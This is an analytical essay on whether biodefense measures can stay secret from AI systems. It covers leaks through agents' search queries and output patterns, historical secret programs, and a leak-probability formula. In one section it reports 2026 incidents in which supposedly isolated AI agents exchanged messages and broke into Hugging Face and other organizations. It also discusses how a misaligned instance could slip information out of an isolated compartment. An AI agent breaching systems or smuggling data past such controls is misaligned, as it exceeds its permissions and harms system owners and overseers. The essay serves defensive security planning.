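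In one example, an agent looks up how much a grocery chain's online traffic grew in 2020, then searches for something else that involves the figure 15%. Neither search reveals much alone, but an observer who sees both can conclude that the chain's traffic grew by 15%.

The researchers counted a leak if the observer got at least one private fact fully or partly right. They tested six models and then trained one of them, a small model with about 4 billion parameters, in two different ways:

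| Version of the small model | Tasks fully solved | Tasks with a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.7% | 34.0% |
| Trained only to solve the tasks | 59.3% | 51.8% |
| Trained to solve them and protect privacy | 58.1% | 6.5% |

Training for success alone made the leaks worse, partly because the agent learned to search more. That is worrying because most customers pay for success. Telling the original model to be careful reduced its leaks only to 25.5%, mainly because it searched less.

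The privacy training worked much better. A separate model estimated how much each batch of searches would reveal, both alone and together with earlier ones, and the agent earned less reward when the estimate was higher. The trained agent still searched more often than the original, but it named the company in 16.8% of its queries instead of 42.9%. When the researchers also used automatic filtering to remove every name from the queries, leaks fell to 1.1%, but the agent solved only 52.6% of the tasks.

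These percentages depend on how capable the observer is. On a set of 100 tasks, the usual observer found leaks in 7.3% of the privacy-trained agent's attempts, while a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, found them in 14.3%. The same defense may therefore look worse as observer models improve.

However, the observer saw every query from one task with nothing else mixed in, a setup Gurung and colleagues describe as a stress test. Another instance of the same AI wouldn't normally see those queries. It would need access to the search company's records or to a model trained on them. A program can also close this channel completely by having its agents search a downloaded copy of the web instead.

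### Traces in ordinary output

An instance can also give away a secret without mentioning it. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, gave eight commercial models a random number and told them to keep it confidential. All eight refused every direct request for it. The researchers then sent ordinary, unrelated requests and trained separate programs to guess the number from the answers.

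The best programs recovered two-digit numbers every time from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With four-digit numbers, they recovered all four digits in 82% of cases for Opus and 44% for Gemini, where guessing would succeed once in 10,000 tries. With eight-digit numbers, they recovered at best 41% of individual digits, compared with 10% by chance. On two smaller models, GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, they did no better than chance for numbers with four or more digits.

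The researchers think the main cause is avoidance. A model told to protect a value tends to avoid it in other answers too, and the pattern becomes noticeable over many answers. Flyorov noticed the missing fission papers in a similar way. Models that avoided the value more also leaked more, as did models with more elaborate instructions. When the confidentiality instruction for Opus grew from one short line to a long policy, the share of digits that a program could recover rose from about 5%, which is no better than guessing, to 64%. A security officer who writes a long policy to protect the factory's output could therefore make that output easier to guess.

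To infer the figure of 40,000 courses this way, an observer would have to know how many digits it has and collect many answers from an instance that still had the number in its context and had been told to protect that particular value. Inferring a figure from a production report with 300 figures and no such instruction would be much harder. In a more realistic test, the researchers tried to infer facts such as health conditions from an assistant's routine writing. Their program detected 64% of the facts that were present but, by the study's figures, also wrongly reported about 32% of those that were absent.

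This channel is therefore a reason not to give an instance a secret it doesn't need, even with instructions not to repeat it, but it is probably not the first thing a vaccine company should worry about. All of these leaks were also accidental. If two instances could access the same document, a misaligned one would have easier ways to deliberately pass the other a number.

### Agents that did not stay isolated

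Several incidents in 2026 gave reason to doubt that the AI systems companies call "isolated" really are. In July, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

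METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored. To do that, they pooled what they found and entered a system they had no permission to enter. An agent with a research task at a drug company might have an equally ordinary reason to look at a rival's production data, so secrets could be at risk even from agents that have no plan to harm people.

Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured tests. Vivian Dong of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the group that helped obtain the Pentagon contracts, pointed out to Biddle that the same technology now informs military decisions.

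Neither company said that its agents had reached a classified network or biodefense records, so these incidents are weak evidence about the most protected systems. They are better evidence about the contractor's systems, because a drug manufacturer's office network is more like Hugging Face's than like a military network with no outside connection. An AI system with hacking skills could skip the other channels and take the production file directly.

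Hundreds of agents cooperated this year without anyone asking them to, which makes it harder to argue that copies of a model will mostly work separately in their own sessions. A security plan should assume that a fact seen by one agent can reach any other agent that it has some way to contact.

### Why a compartment might still hold

The agents in the tests could exchange messages because they were connected. An instance running on a computer with no connection outside a locked room can't send a message out, however capable it is. Somebody copies the model's weights into the room once, the instance reads the antiviral report there, and the public copies of the same model receive nothing.

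Suppliers already sell systems for running AI on classified data. ExecutiveBiz's *BigBear.ai Expands DOW GenAI Platform, Sunsets Ask Sage* describes a device that runs AI models locally, with no outside connection, for data up to Top Secret and the intelligence compartments above it. In *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment*, Edwards (2026) reports that Oracle says its government cloud supports Top Secret work and special access programs, the military's name for compartments. These are the sellers' own claims, so it would be sensible to have independent testers attack the systems before trusting them with anything important.

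A good compartment would also limit what each instance can learn. The instance that checks the factory's chemistry and the one that plans deliveries don't need to share chemical details or warehouse addresses with each other. If one of them turned out to be misaligned, it would know only one piece of the defense and have no one to pass it to.

The weak point is that the work eventually has to leave the room. People take summaries, purchase orders and designs out, and they bring software updates in. A misaligned instance could put information into a report that a cleared official then sends to a less protected network, and nobody reads every report closely enough to be sure of catching it. Reviewers can reduce the risk by allowing only short answers in a fixed format, but a design for an antibody can't be that short.

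Isolation also doesn't address Demski's worry, since an AI system could produce a poor design in a locked room as easily as anywhere else.

I expect the worst pressure on compartments to come from the Pentagon itself. In his memo, Feinberg complains that current procedures slow innovation by "trapping vital data in stovepipes". He has a point, since officials do classify too much. But compartments isolate data on purpose. AI tools are most useful when they can search across everything, so each compartment added to a common search system improves the tool but makes the secrets less safe.

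### Building a defense without AI

A government could avoid all these channels by keeping AI out of a program altogether. Staff would work on paper or on computers without AI tools, and suppliers would promise to do the same.

Keeping AI out of these organizations is difficult because ordinary office software now includes AI assistants that summarize email and search files. An accountant at a filter supplier might use one without thinking of it as AI. Managers also encourage AI use. One defense official told Vincent that staff may not bring in a product unless they have run it through AI at least once. A program that excluded AI would need its own computers, its own rules and regular checks, and outside AI systems could still study the traces it left in budgets and purchases.

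The more serious drawback is slower work, and there is very little good evidence about how much slower it would be. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. That twelvefold difference is one person's impression of office work, and the government systems also had AI, in a more restricted form without access to the official's inbox. Such impressions can be badly wrong. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had actually made them 19% slower. The tools have improved a lot since then, so the trial's result is not an estimate of what today's AI can do.

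Even a large speedup on one task may not shorten a whole program much. Suppose a new drug takes five years, with one year for design and four for testing, approval and building the factory. If AI cuts the design year to three months, the program finishes nine months, or 15%, sooner. Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genome becoming public in January 2020, but the FDA didn't authorize the vaccine until December. Trials and manufacturing took most of that time, although AI could speed up parts of those as well.

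But some designs can't be produced without computers. The Livermore team had more than 100 quadrillion possible versions of its antibody and used software to select 376 for laboratory testing. If a new virus escaped the existing antibodies, a team that refused to use AI might lose weeks while people were dying, or fail to find a replacement.

Buying and storing respirators is a very different job. A few dozen people could plan it with spreadsheets, and a few months' delay would matter little if they started well before any attack. They would lose some efficiency and probably make some mistakes that an AI system would have caught.

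A program doesn't have to treat all AI alike. Scientists could design an antibody with specialized software on isolated machines, and leave the number of doses, the factory's output and the delivery plan to people. This would keep most of AI's speed in the design work, where it is hardest to replace, without giving any general-purpose language model the complete plan. For most medical countermeasures, this arrangement seems better than a total ban. It does depend on everyone involved keeping sensitive details out of chatbots, even when writing routine reports.

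## How long have comparable secrets lasted?

Governments hid biological programs and emergency shelters, some of them for decades, before AI systems could read documents such as purchase orders. Five of these cases are the closest we have to a guide to how long a hidden biodefense might stay secret. Two were weapons programs, two concerned American biodefense, and one was a shelter for Congress.

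### Tens of thousands of people and one defector

The Soviet biological weapons program was the biggest of the five secrets. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates its start to about 1928 and a large expansion to about 1972, when countries began signing the Biological Weapons Convention. Biopreparat, an outwardly civilian organization, did much of the new work. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the whole program had 25,000 to 32,000 people in 20 to 30 institutions, but The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'* reports that Biopreparat alone had 50,000 people at 52 sites.

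Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons program but badly underestimated its size. The US alleged that weapons work had caused a 1979 anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk, while Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The first major defection came in October 1989, according to a 2013 publication from CISSM, a research center at the University of Maryland. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's four main institutes, left for Britain. FAS reports that he described an effort ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated.

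Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, defected in autumn 1992. That year President Boris Yeltsin publicly admitted that the program had violated the Convention. The expanded program had lasted about 17 years before a senior insider talked, and about 20 before the government admitted to it.

Much of the Soviet biological weapons program is still secret. Zilinskas reports that Russia has never declassified the program's documents, and that the military institutes were still closed to outsiders in 2016. In another article, he writes that the military's share of the work was larger and more important than Biopreparat's. Most of what outsiders know comes from Biopreparat's scientists, who weren't cleared to know how senior officials made decisions. They still learned some of the military's secrets, because military scientists talked about them while working or relaxing with them.

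A compartmented part of a program can therefore stay secret after the rest is exposed. By 2016 the government's papers on the 1972 expansion had been secret for more than 40 years, over twice as long as the program went without a senior member defecting.

Soviet leaders had also disagreed about how much to reveal. In February 1938 Kliment Voroshilov, who headed the armed forces, announced that the country was "fully prepared" to answer a biological attack in kind. The announcement might have deterred an enemy, but according to Zilinskas, the civilian leadership considered it a gross indiscretion because it wanted the world to think that only capitalist states had such weapons.

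### Purchases that exposed one program but not another

Iraq began its biological weapons program in 1974 and may have suspended the military side between 1979 and 1985, according to The Washington Institute's *Iraq's Biological Warfare Program* (1998). After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and sent inspectors. Iraq denied ever having had an offensive biological program.

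According to FAS, the inspectors reviewed all their evidence in the autumn of 1994 and tried to account for the equipment and laboratory supplies that Iraq had acquired. In December they asked several governments for information about sales. Israel supplied copies of a British company's sales records from the 1980s, according to intelligence experts cited by JTA, a news agency. Hospitals also use these supplies, but Iraq had bought far more than its claimed medical use required. *Iraq's Biological Weapons Program* reports that Iraq had tried to explain the purchases with forged documents.

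The inspectors reported in the UN Security Council's *Note by the Secretary-General* (June 1995) that Iraq had obtained or sought everything it needed to produce biological weapons. Because Iraq could not account for all of these items, the inspectors concluded there was a high risk that it had used some of them to produce such weapons. They based this conclusion on Iraq's purchases, although they had also flown 830 surveillance missions over the country by the end of May.

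A second UN Security Council *Note by the Secretary-General* (October 1995) reports that on July 1 Iraq admitted producing biological agents for offensive use but denied putting any into weapons. On August 7 General Hussein Kamel Hassan, who had run the banned programs for long periods, left Baghdad for Jordan. Ten days later Iraq disclosed a much more extensive program, including filled weapons, and blamed the general for hiding it. The inspectors hadn't interviewed him yet, so Iraq presumably disclosed this because his former colleagues expected him to talk.

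Trade records held abroad exposed the program's existence, but its scale came out only after an insider left. The program had stayed hidden for about 21 years from its start, or about ten if Iraq really did revive it in 1985. False records also misled inspectors for a while. In 1992 Iraq claimed to have destroyed 89 missiles when it had destroyed 83, to hide that it was making its own missile engines. The inspectors established the true number only in 1995.

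The American case was very different. On September 4, 2001, *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001) revealed in The New York Times that the US had been running secret biological projects for several years to understand what an attacker might do. In one of them, Bacchus, a team tested whether it could buy the equipment for a small biological plant without attracting attention, and reportedly succeeded.

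The projects began under President Clinton, so they had been secret for less than nine years. Infection Control Today's *US Government Admits to Defensive Germ Research* (2001) reports that the National Security Council and the relevant committees of Congress knew about the research. According to RFE/RL (2001), the White House acknowledged the research on the day of the article and called it purely defensive.

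The reporters relied on government officials and any records they found. Bacchus therefore shows that a small program can buy ordinary equipment unnoticed when nobody is looking for it. The inspectors in Iraq were looking, and they could ask other governments for a supplier's records. A program that made only a few purchases would also have been harder for them to find than one that bought far more than any hospital needed.

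Exposure did the US little immediate harm. Brugger (2001), in *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*, found that other governments said little, although the US had recently rejected a proposed agreement to enforce the Convention. The attacks of September 11 came a week after the article that exposed the research and probably drew attention away from it.

### A bunker under a hotel

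The Greenbrier, a luxury hotel in West Virginia, hid a bunker where Congress could have met during a nuclear war. Congressional leaders said its existence had been a closely guarded secret since 1958, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Has Cold-War Era Hidden Bunker*. FAS reports that construction started in 1959 and took two and a half years. Forsythe Associates, a company officially responsible for the hotel's television services, provided cover for the site.

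Few people in Congress or the executive branch knew about the bunker, but it was harder to hide from the neighbors. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Town That Kept Its Nuclear Bunker a Secret for Three Decades* credits local discretion for keeping the bunker secret from the rest of the country for nearly 35 years. In an excerpt on the history website Bunk, a lifelong county resident calls the bunker the definition of an open secret.

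In 1992 the journalist Ted Gup asked the hotel for a room in the wing above the bunker. Guests never requested that wing, so the hotel looked into his background and learned that he had already written about a similar government site. The hotel's president wanted to talk him out of the story, but the government would not help, according to Deseret News' *Hotel executive tried to stop story but government wouldn't help*. Officials acknowledged the bunker on May 29, and The Washington Post published Gup's article two days later.

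Some congressional leaders complained that the article had ruined the bunker's security and usefulness. Time's *A Brief History of the Greenbrier Resort* reports that Richard Gephardt, then House majority leader, thought the country should probably mothball the bunker anyway. The government closed it three years later.

A warehouse of medical supplies would be about as hard to move as the bunker, and it too would have neighbors, drivers and repair crews. In the 1970s such people's guesses mostly stayed in town, but now someone can post them online, where an AI system may find them. Gup gave the hotel some warning by asking for a particular room, but an AI system that only reads public posts and property records would give the warehouse's owners none.

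### Data that may or may not have leaked

BioWatch is an American program that places air samplers in more than 30 cities to look for signs of a biological attack. *The Government's Bioterror-Response Website May Be Leaking Sensitive Data* (Government Executive, December 2018) reported that government inspectors and a former employee considered the program's website insecure. The site remained online until May 2019.

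In August 2019, the Los Angeles Times reported that for more than a decade hackers could have attacked a website holding data from a Department of Homeland Security bioterror defense program. The data included the locations of at least some samplers (Baumgaertner, 2019, *It was sensitive data from a U.S. anti-terror program*) and the results of tests for possible pathogens (SecurityInfoWatch, *Sensitive data from DHS bioterror defense program was easily accessible online*). A private contractor ran the site outside the government's own network, and officials didn't know whether hackers had ever taken anything, according to the newspaper's account as cited in Handelman (2019), *DHS Stored Bioterrorism Data On Unsecured Servers*.

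Nobody can therefore say how long this secret lasted. Intruders may never have targeted the site, or may have copied everything in the first year. A cautious official has to assume that an adversary has the data.

The five cases compare as follows:

| Secret | People involved | How long it lasted | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded Soviet weapons program | Tens of thousands of staff, most without the full picture | About 17 years before a senior defection | Defectors, then an official admission |
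| Iraq's weapons program | No reliable count | About 21 years, or ten from its possible revival | Foreign sales records, then an insider's departure |
| US defensive projects | No published count | Less than nine years | Reporters and officials |
| Greenbrier bunker | A few senior officials, plus site staff and suspicious neighbors | About 34 years | A reporter |
| BioWatch sampler locations | Program staff and contractors | Unknown | Possibly nobody, though the data were vulnerable for over a decade |

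The Greenbrier stayed secret longest, and the Soviet program stayed secret surprisingly long for its size. There are too few cases to tell whether these differences are due to the number of people involved or to something else, such as the Soviet Union's harsh treatment of anyone who talked.

### A formula for leaks

In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) tried to calculate how long a group can keep a secret, in order to test conspiracy theories such as the claim that NASA faked the Moon landings. He assumed that each person has the same small chance of leaking each year, whether deliberately or by accident, that people leak independently, and that one leak is enough to expose everything.

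If *N* people know the secret and *p* is the yearly chance that any one of them leaks it, the chance that none of them leaks it in a given year is (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Grimes treats that as a constant rate of failure, so the chance that the secret has failed within *t* years is:

*L* = 1 − exp(−*t*(1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*))

Suppose 10,000 people know the secret and *p* is 4 in a million. The chance of a leak in one year is then about 3.9%. Over ten years, the exponent is about −0.39, which gives a 32% chance of a leak. For 500 people, the chance is 0.2% in one year and about 2% over ten years.

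| People who know | Failure within 10 years | Failure within 25 years | Years until failure reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 32% | 62% | 18 |
| 2,000 | 8% | 18% | 87 |
| 500 | 2% | 5% | 347 |
| 50 | 0.2% | 0.5% | about 3,500 |

The last figure is not believable, because no government office has lasted 3,500 years, and someone would find the secret in an archive or dig up the bunker long before then. But the formula reasonably implies that a secret must be kept to a smaller group if it is to last longer. With Grimes's value for *p*, keeping the chance of a leak below 5% limits the group to 1,257 members for ten years and 502 for 25 years.

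The Soviet program roughly fits the formula if 30,000 people knew about it from 1972, which gives an 85% chance of exposure by 1989, when Pasechnik defected. But many employees knew only their own laboratory's work, so the right number could be much smaller. With 3,000 people, the chance falls to 18%.

### What is wrong with the formula

Grimes estimated *p* from three scandals: the National Security Agency's internet surveillance, which Edward Snowden exposed in 2013; the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated; and faulty forensic work at the FBI. For each scandal, he took the number of people involved and the years until exposure, and assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by then. He then calculated the smallest *p* that would give that chance.

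The surveillance and Tuskegee cases both gave about 4 in a million. The FBI case gave 245 in a million, about 60 times as much. At the FBI rate, the chance of a leak among 500 people within ten years rises from 2% to 68%. Officials planning a secret program can't determine from three scandals which figure applies to their staff.

The number of people who knew is also very uncertain. For the surveillance case, Grimes acknowledged that far fewer than the agency's 30,000 staff probably knew about the program, but he deliberately counted them all, which makes secrets look easier to keep. If only 1,000 had known, the same calculation would give a *p* of about 120 in a million. Tuskegee is an odd choice too, because the researchers published results in medical journals for decades, where doctors could read about the study long before a former health official took the story to the press.

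Grimes used only secrets that came out, which could make *p* too high. He admits this but thinks his generous counts of the people involved more than make up for it. He may be right, but he has no count of successful secrets to check this against. In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, Hagen (2022) examines four sources that other scholars had cited for the claim that conspiracies usually fail, especially Grimes's paper, and finds their arguments unconvincing.

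The original paper also contained a mathematical mistake. Grimes allowed the number of people who know a secret to fall as they die, but multiplied the current yearly risk by all the years that had passed. In one of his graphs, the chance that a secret has already been exposed rises to 38% after 29 years and then falls, which is impossible because a secret can't become unexposed. Readers objected within a week in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016), and the journalist Martin Robbins criticized the calculations in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* (Robbins, 2017). Grimes's later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, adds up the risk from each moment instead. The correction doesn't change the worked examples here, because they keep the number of people constant.

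For biodefense, the formula's most serious gap is that it covers only leaks by insiders. Grimes says that discovery from outside would make failure more likely, but he doesn't estimate by how much. Foreign sales records helped expose Iraq's program, and the formula doesn't account for such evidence. A program with 50 loyal employees might have almost no risk of an insider leak and still leave contracts that an AI system can piece together.

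His three scandals also involved conduct that at least one insider thought was wrong. A nurse or accountant who learned about a hidden stockpile of respirators would have less reason to call a newspaper. The chance of a deliberate leak should be lower for many defenses, although it could be high for secret work with dangerous pathogens or for a badly run stockpile. Accidents like the BioWatch website could still happen.

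### Do secrets fail sooner now?

Peter Swire, a Georgia Tech professor who had served on President Obama's intelligence review group, argues in *The Declining Half-Life of Secrets* (2015) that many intelligence secrets that might once have lasted 25 or 50 years now come out much earlier. The 25 years refers to a rule that American agencies must normally declassify their documents after that time.

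In his preview of the paper for Just Security, Swire gives several reasons. Computers and the internet let people copy files and publish them without a newspaper's help. Daniel Ellsberg struggled to get the Pentagon Papers into print in 1971, while WikiLeaks could post its files itself. Outsiders can also combine small observations more easily, as when amateur astronomers around the world track spy satellites.

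Swire thinks the people who keep secrets have changed too. Agencies now rely more on contractors who move between jobs, and some of these contractors have listed the names of classified programs on LinkedIn. He reports that nobody he spoke to in the intelligence agencies considered Snowden a whistleblower, while a leader at a large technology company thought more than 90% of its staff would. An agency that hires from both groups can't count on its staff to agree about what should be secret.

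His remaining argument is about electronic surveillance. During the Cold War, American agencies could listen to Soviet communications from a distance, with help from a few trusted telephone companies. Now they break into devices and networks that ordinary people also use, so the owners could notice and insiders have a reason to object. This argument applies less to biodefense, because stockpiling masks doesn't involve spying on anyone. The number of companies involved might still matter, because a government that buys from many small suppliers has more employees who could reveal the secret.

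Swire supports his claim with examples and doesn't measure a half-life. One example is the 2015 theft of US government personnel records on 22 million people, but a single enormous breach doesn't show how quickly a typical secret gets out. The Soviet and Greenbrier secrets lasted longer than the newer American ones, but this only weakly supports his claim. The cases differ in many other ways, and reporters exposed the US defensive projects in 2001, before social media or WikiLeaks.

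His idea corresponds to an increase in *p* in Grimes's formula. If new technology made each person ten times as likely to leak, a 500-person secret would reach a 50% chance of failure in about 35 years instead of 347. Its chance of failing within ten years would rise from 2% to 18%. Swire doesn't estimate the size of the increase, so the factor of ten is only illustrative.

As a practical test, he suggests asking how a secret would look on the front page of a newspaper. A government could probably defend a hidden reserve of respirators to the public easily. Bacchus was harder to defend because it resembled the activity the Convention was supposed to stop.

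### The secrets that nobody has found

The largest problem with all this evidence is that it leaves out secrets that never came out. Suppose governments had hidden 100 programs since 1950, and five had become public after an average of 20 years. Historians could study only those five, and might conclude that such secrets always come out, after about 20 years on average, when the other 95 were still hidden. We don't know the real numbers, so the cases can show that secrets of a certain size sometimes last for decades, but not how often they do.

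An opposite bias makes secrets seem to have lasted longer than they did, because the dates record when the public learned a secret, and an adversary may have learned it much earlier. Britain heard Pasechnik's account in 1989, more than two years before Yeltsin's public admission. If Soviet spies learned about the Greenbrier bunker in 1965 and never revealed it, the bunker would still count as a secret kept for 34 years. For defense against an attack, the date that matters is when the adversary learned the secret, which is often unknown.

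All five cases also predate AI systems that can read public records in bulk. Nobody was checking suppliers' sales for signs of a project like Bacchus, and the Greenbrier's neighbors had no easy way to compare their suspicions with its construction records. AI systems can now do such checks easily, so a 34-year secret from that period is a poor basis for planning a new one.

It isn't obvious how to apply Grimes's formula to AI systems. If AI does the work of 400 people on a 500-person project, fewer people can leak the secret, which should help it last. But the formula assumes that leaks are independent. Copies of a model have the same weights, so a tendency that makes one copy leak probably makes the others leak too.

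## Which capabilities could stay hidden, and for how long?

The historical cases don't give one lifetime that a government could apply to every biodefense. A mask in a nurse's locker and an untested antibody in a laboratory freezer involve different people and leave different traces, so each defense needs its own estimate. Five questions help in making one:

1. How many people must know about the defense?
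2. How large is its footprint, meaning the traces it leaves in money, buildings, purchases, staff and paperwork?
3. Does it need outside approval or trials?
4. Must the public take part?
5. Does anyone need AI to build or run it?

A project can hide its purpose from most of the people who work on it. Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that most staff at a large Soviet plague institute believed they were protecting people from plague, while an inner circle used their results to make weapons. Warehouse workers could likewise store boxes of filters without knowing what the filters were for. Dividing knowledge this way works less well against AI, because an assistant with permission to search all of an institute's files could read both groups' work.

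These estimates are for a new program that officials try to hide from the start. They assume ordinary commercial AI systems, which can search the public record and may work for suppliers but have no access to classified networks. A break-in could expose any of these secrets in a day.

### Respirators

A reusable respirator is a flexible facepiece with replaceable filters. FAS's *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* says that one costs $20 to $40 and can last a worker thousands of shifts. The US stockpile had about 540 million disposable N95 masks in 2022, or roughly 11 for each of the country's 50 million essential workers.

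At those prices, one reusable respirator for each of these workers would cost $1 billion to $2 billion. The respirators would take up about 1.5% of the space of an equivalent supply of disposable masks, so a government could hide the warehouse fairly easily. The purchase would be harder to hide, because suppliers would struggle to make an offer without knowing roughly how many masks the buyer wants. In June 2026 the Defense Health Agency asked companies about supplying up to 9 million N95s, far fewer than a whole country would need (*Market Research for Vendor-Managed Inventory of Pandemic PPE and Medical Supplies*, 2026).

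The purchases also have to continue. Snyder-Beattie gave his mask a shelf life of 20 years, but FAS says that facepieces often last ten years and filters five. CDC's *Tips for Managing Personal Protective Equipment in Your Stockpile* also warns that a respirator's parts can expire at different times. If filters last five years, a government would have to buy them in secret four times over 20 years.

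How well the masks work couldn't stay secret. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) approved 528 respirators in 2025, according to AMMA (2026), an association of medical manufacturers. NIOSH publishes both approvals and withdrawals. In March, AIHA's *NIOSH Grants Request from Reusable Respirators to Rescind One Approval* (2026) reported that a manufacturer had given up its approval for the ElastoMaskPro, one of two products that FAS had named as examples of the newest generation.

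Buyers use NIOSH's public list of approved respirators to recognize fakes, and NIOSH has identified 1,245 fraudulent online listings since May 2025. A secret model wouldn't be on the list, so it would look like a counterfeit to a nurse. Tight-fitting respirators also have to seal against the face, so CDC advises employers to find out which models their workers have already been fitted for, which employers can't do if the model's name is secret.

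Any secrecy about how many masks are stockpiled probably ends once people need them. In April 2020, the U.S. health department confirmed that it was sending out the last of its protective equipment (Biesecker, 2020, *U.S. federal stockpile of medical protective gear is almost empty*). A House committee had released documents about the shipments that day.

### Cleaner indoor air

Far-ultraviolet lamps give off light that inactivates airborne microbes but barely penetrates skin. Vapor from propylene glycol, which theaters use in fog machines, is another possibility. Snyder-Beattie says that it dries out pathogens and damages their membranes, and that the US has enough propylene glycol to treat all its industrial floor space and many homes around the clock.

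Glycol has an unusual advantage for secrecy because industry already makes it in large quantities for other purposes. The government might need only a plan to redirect the supply, not a stockpile. But people would have to run suitable machines in millions of rooms, and they would want to know how much vapor to use, whether it was safe for someone with asthma, and how it would affect smoke alarms. If the instructions stayed secret until an attack, building managers would be trying them for the first time during the emergency.

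Far-ultraviolet lamps would also be hard to keep secret, because manufacturers need large sales to bring the price down and building owners need published safety tests before they buy. Anyone can also buy a lamp and measure its output. A government could secretly improve the air in one headquarters, where only a few engineers would need to know, but it couldn't keep the work secret across a whole country without giving up most of the benefit.

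### Medicines already in use

For licensed vaccines and drugs, the main things left to hide are the number and location of usable doses. ASPR's *Inventory Overview* lists the stockpile's contents by category, such as antivirals and antitoxins, without quantities or locations. But many people outside government know the locations, because commercial logistics companies manage the stockpile's warehouses and transport (Christie 2026, *Strategic National Stockpile Overview*). These companies probably use AI for some of their office work, and they have the addresses in their ordinary business records.

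The locations may also be the most valuable of these secrets. ASPR's *Preparedness Starts with Ready Jurisdictions* (2026) says the stockpile may be the only source of some countermeasures, so an attacker who destroyed those supplies could leave hospitals with no other way to get them.

The government could fairly easily hide how much of its aging drug stockpile is still usable. When the FDA tests these drugs, it usually extends their shelf life by 12 to 24 months the first time. Since 2012 the stockpile has not printed the new dates on the boxes. ASPR announces them in letters to doctors or on its website, but for drugs that stay in federal warehouses, it could perhaps withhold the results until it ships them. Outsiders would then underestimate the usable stock, which would work against deterrence.

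Suppliers are harder to keep quiet. In February, Emergent BioSolutions (2026) announced that it would sell four countermeasures to Canada for up to about 140 million Canadian dollars. The company makes the drug substance continuously and turns some of it into finished products each year. A count of finished doses alone would therefore miss part of the supply, but the company explained the arrangement in its press release.

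Finland offers a better model of what to show and what to hide. It tells the public that its emergency stocks include nine months of grain and five months of fuel, but keeps the locations secret (Eriksson, 2026, *Så länge räcker beredskapslagren*). Nordic Labour Journal's *Finnish preparedness* gives the same quantities and adds that Finland also stores medical products. The same policy would suit vaccines well.

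Finland's two European Union stockpiles follow a similar pattern. The National Emergency Supply Agency's *Finland exercises use of EU strategic stockpiles* says the first contains protective equipment and medical supplies for accidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear hazards. Hansel, Finland's public purchasing company, values the two stockpiles at €305 million combined. Hansel helped buy some of the protective equipment by tender, so bidders would have learned some details too.

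### Medicines not yet in trials

A candidate is a possible vaccine or drug that scientists haven't yet tested in people. Judged by most of the five questions, it would be relatively easy to keep secret. The work may need only a few dozen people, fits in one laboratory, and doesn't yet have to involve regulators or the public. But scientists increasingly use AI to design candidates, which makes them harder to hide from AI systems, though this design work could be done on isolated machines.

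A candidate drug, such as an antibody, usually stops being secret when it becomes useful. Testing whether it is safe involves volunteers, doctors and regulators, and making doses requires a factory with outside suppliers. A government could keep a promising antibody secret in a freezer for ten years, but the antibody would provide very little defense during that time.

A country could build a factory openly but hide which vaccine or drug candidates it planned to make there. An attacker would then know that the country could respond quickly, but not exactly what it had ready. The factory's staff would still need practice, which they could get by making an ordinary licensed product. Another laboratory might discover the same candidate, though, and that becomes more likely as more teams use similar AI tools on the same problem.

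### Sensors and sequencing

Air samplers test for known threats in particular places. Sequencing programs read the genetic material in samples such as wastewater, which can also reveal an unfamiliar pathogen. These programs are meant to prevent a pathogen from spreading undetected, as HIV did for decades.

The existence of a large network is hard to hide from the people who own the buildings, collect the samples and run the laboratories. Local health officials also have to know what an alarm means. Sampling locations can stay private longer, although one contractor's poor security can expose them, as the BioWatch website showed. The system's sensitivity could stay secret longest, even from an attacker who knows the network exists, because a small team can measure it in a closed laboratory.

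That secrecy would also protect a bad system from criticism. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2015 that the Department of Homeland Security lacked reliable information about what BioWatch could do. Vetted outside testers could reduce this risk without publishing their results.

Other detection systems look for warning signs in people's behavior. RAND (2026) recommends nine measures against biological attacks that use AI, including systems that find suspicious patterns in events that each seem harmless. This is a defensive use of mosaic inference. RAND argues that it needs shared infrastructure that no company, agency or country can build alone, so its existence couldn't stay secret. But participants could send in their data without learning how a central team combined it.

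### Screening DNA orders

Many companies that make DNA to order for laboratories screen their orders to keep dangerous material away from people who shouldn't have it. They compare each order with a list of hazardous sequences and check who the customer is. Customers encounter this screening whenever they place an order, and it can deter only those who know about it.

A complete list of dangerous sequences would itself be dangerous, so SecureDNA, a free screening system, uses encryption to avoid giving its hazard list to every supplier. The supplier's software divides an order into short pieces and disguises them. Several independent computers, each with one part of a secret key, then help encode the pieces, and the system compares the result with a hazard list encoded the same way. This keeps the list hidden from the supplier and the order hidden from the people who run the system.

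Most of the list isn't secret, since governments publish which pathogens they regulate. Encryption mainly protects additions, such as a newly discovered, unpublished hazard. Each answer still reveals something about the list, so the operators have to know who is asking and limit the number of questions. The experts who write the list must also keep it away from general-purpose AI systems.

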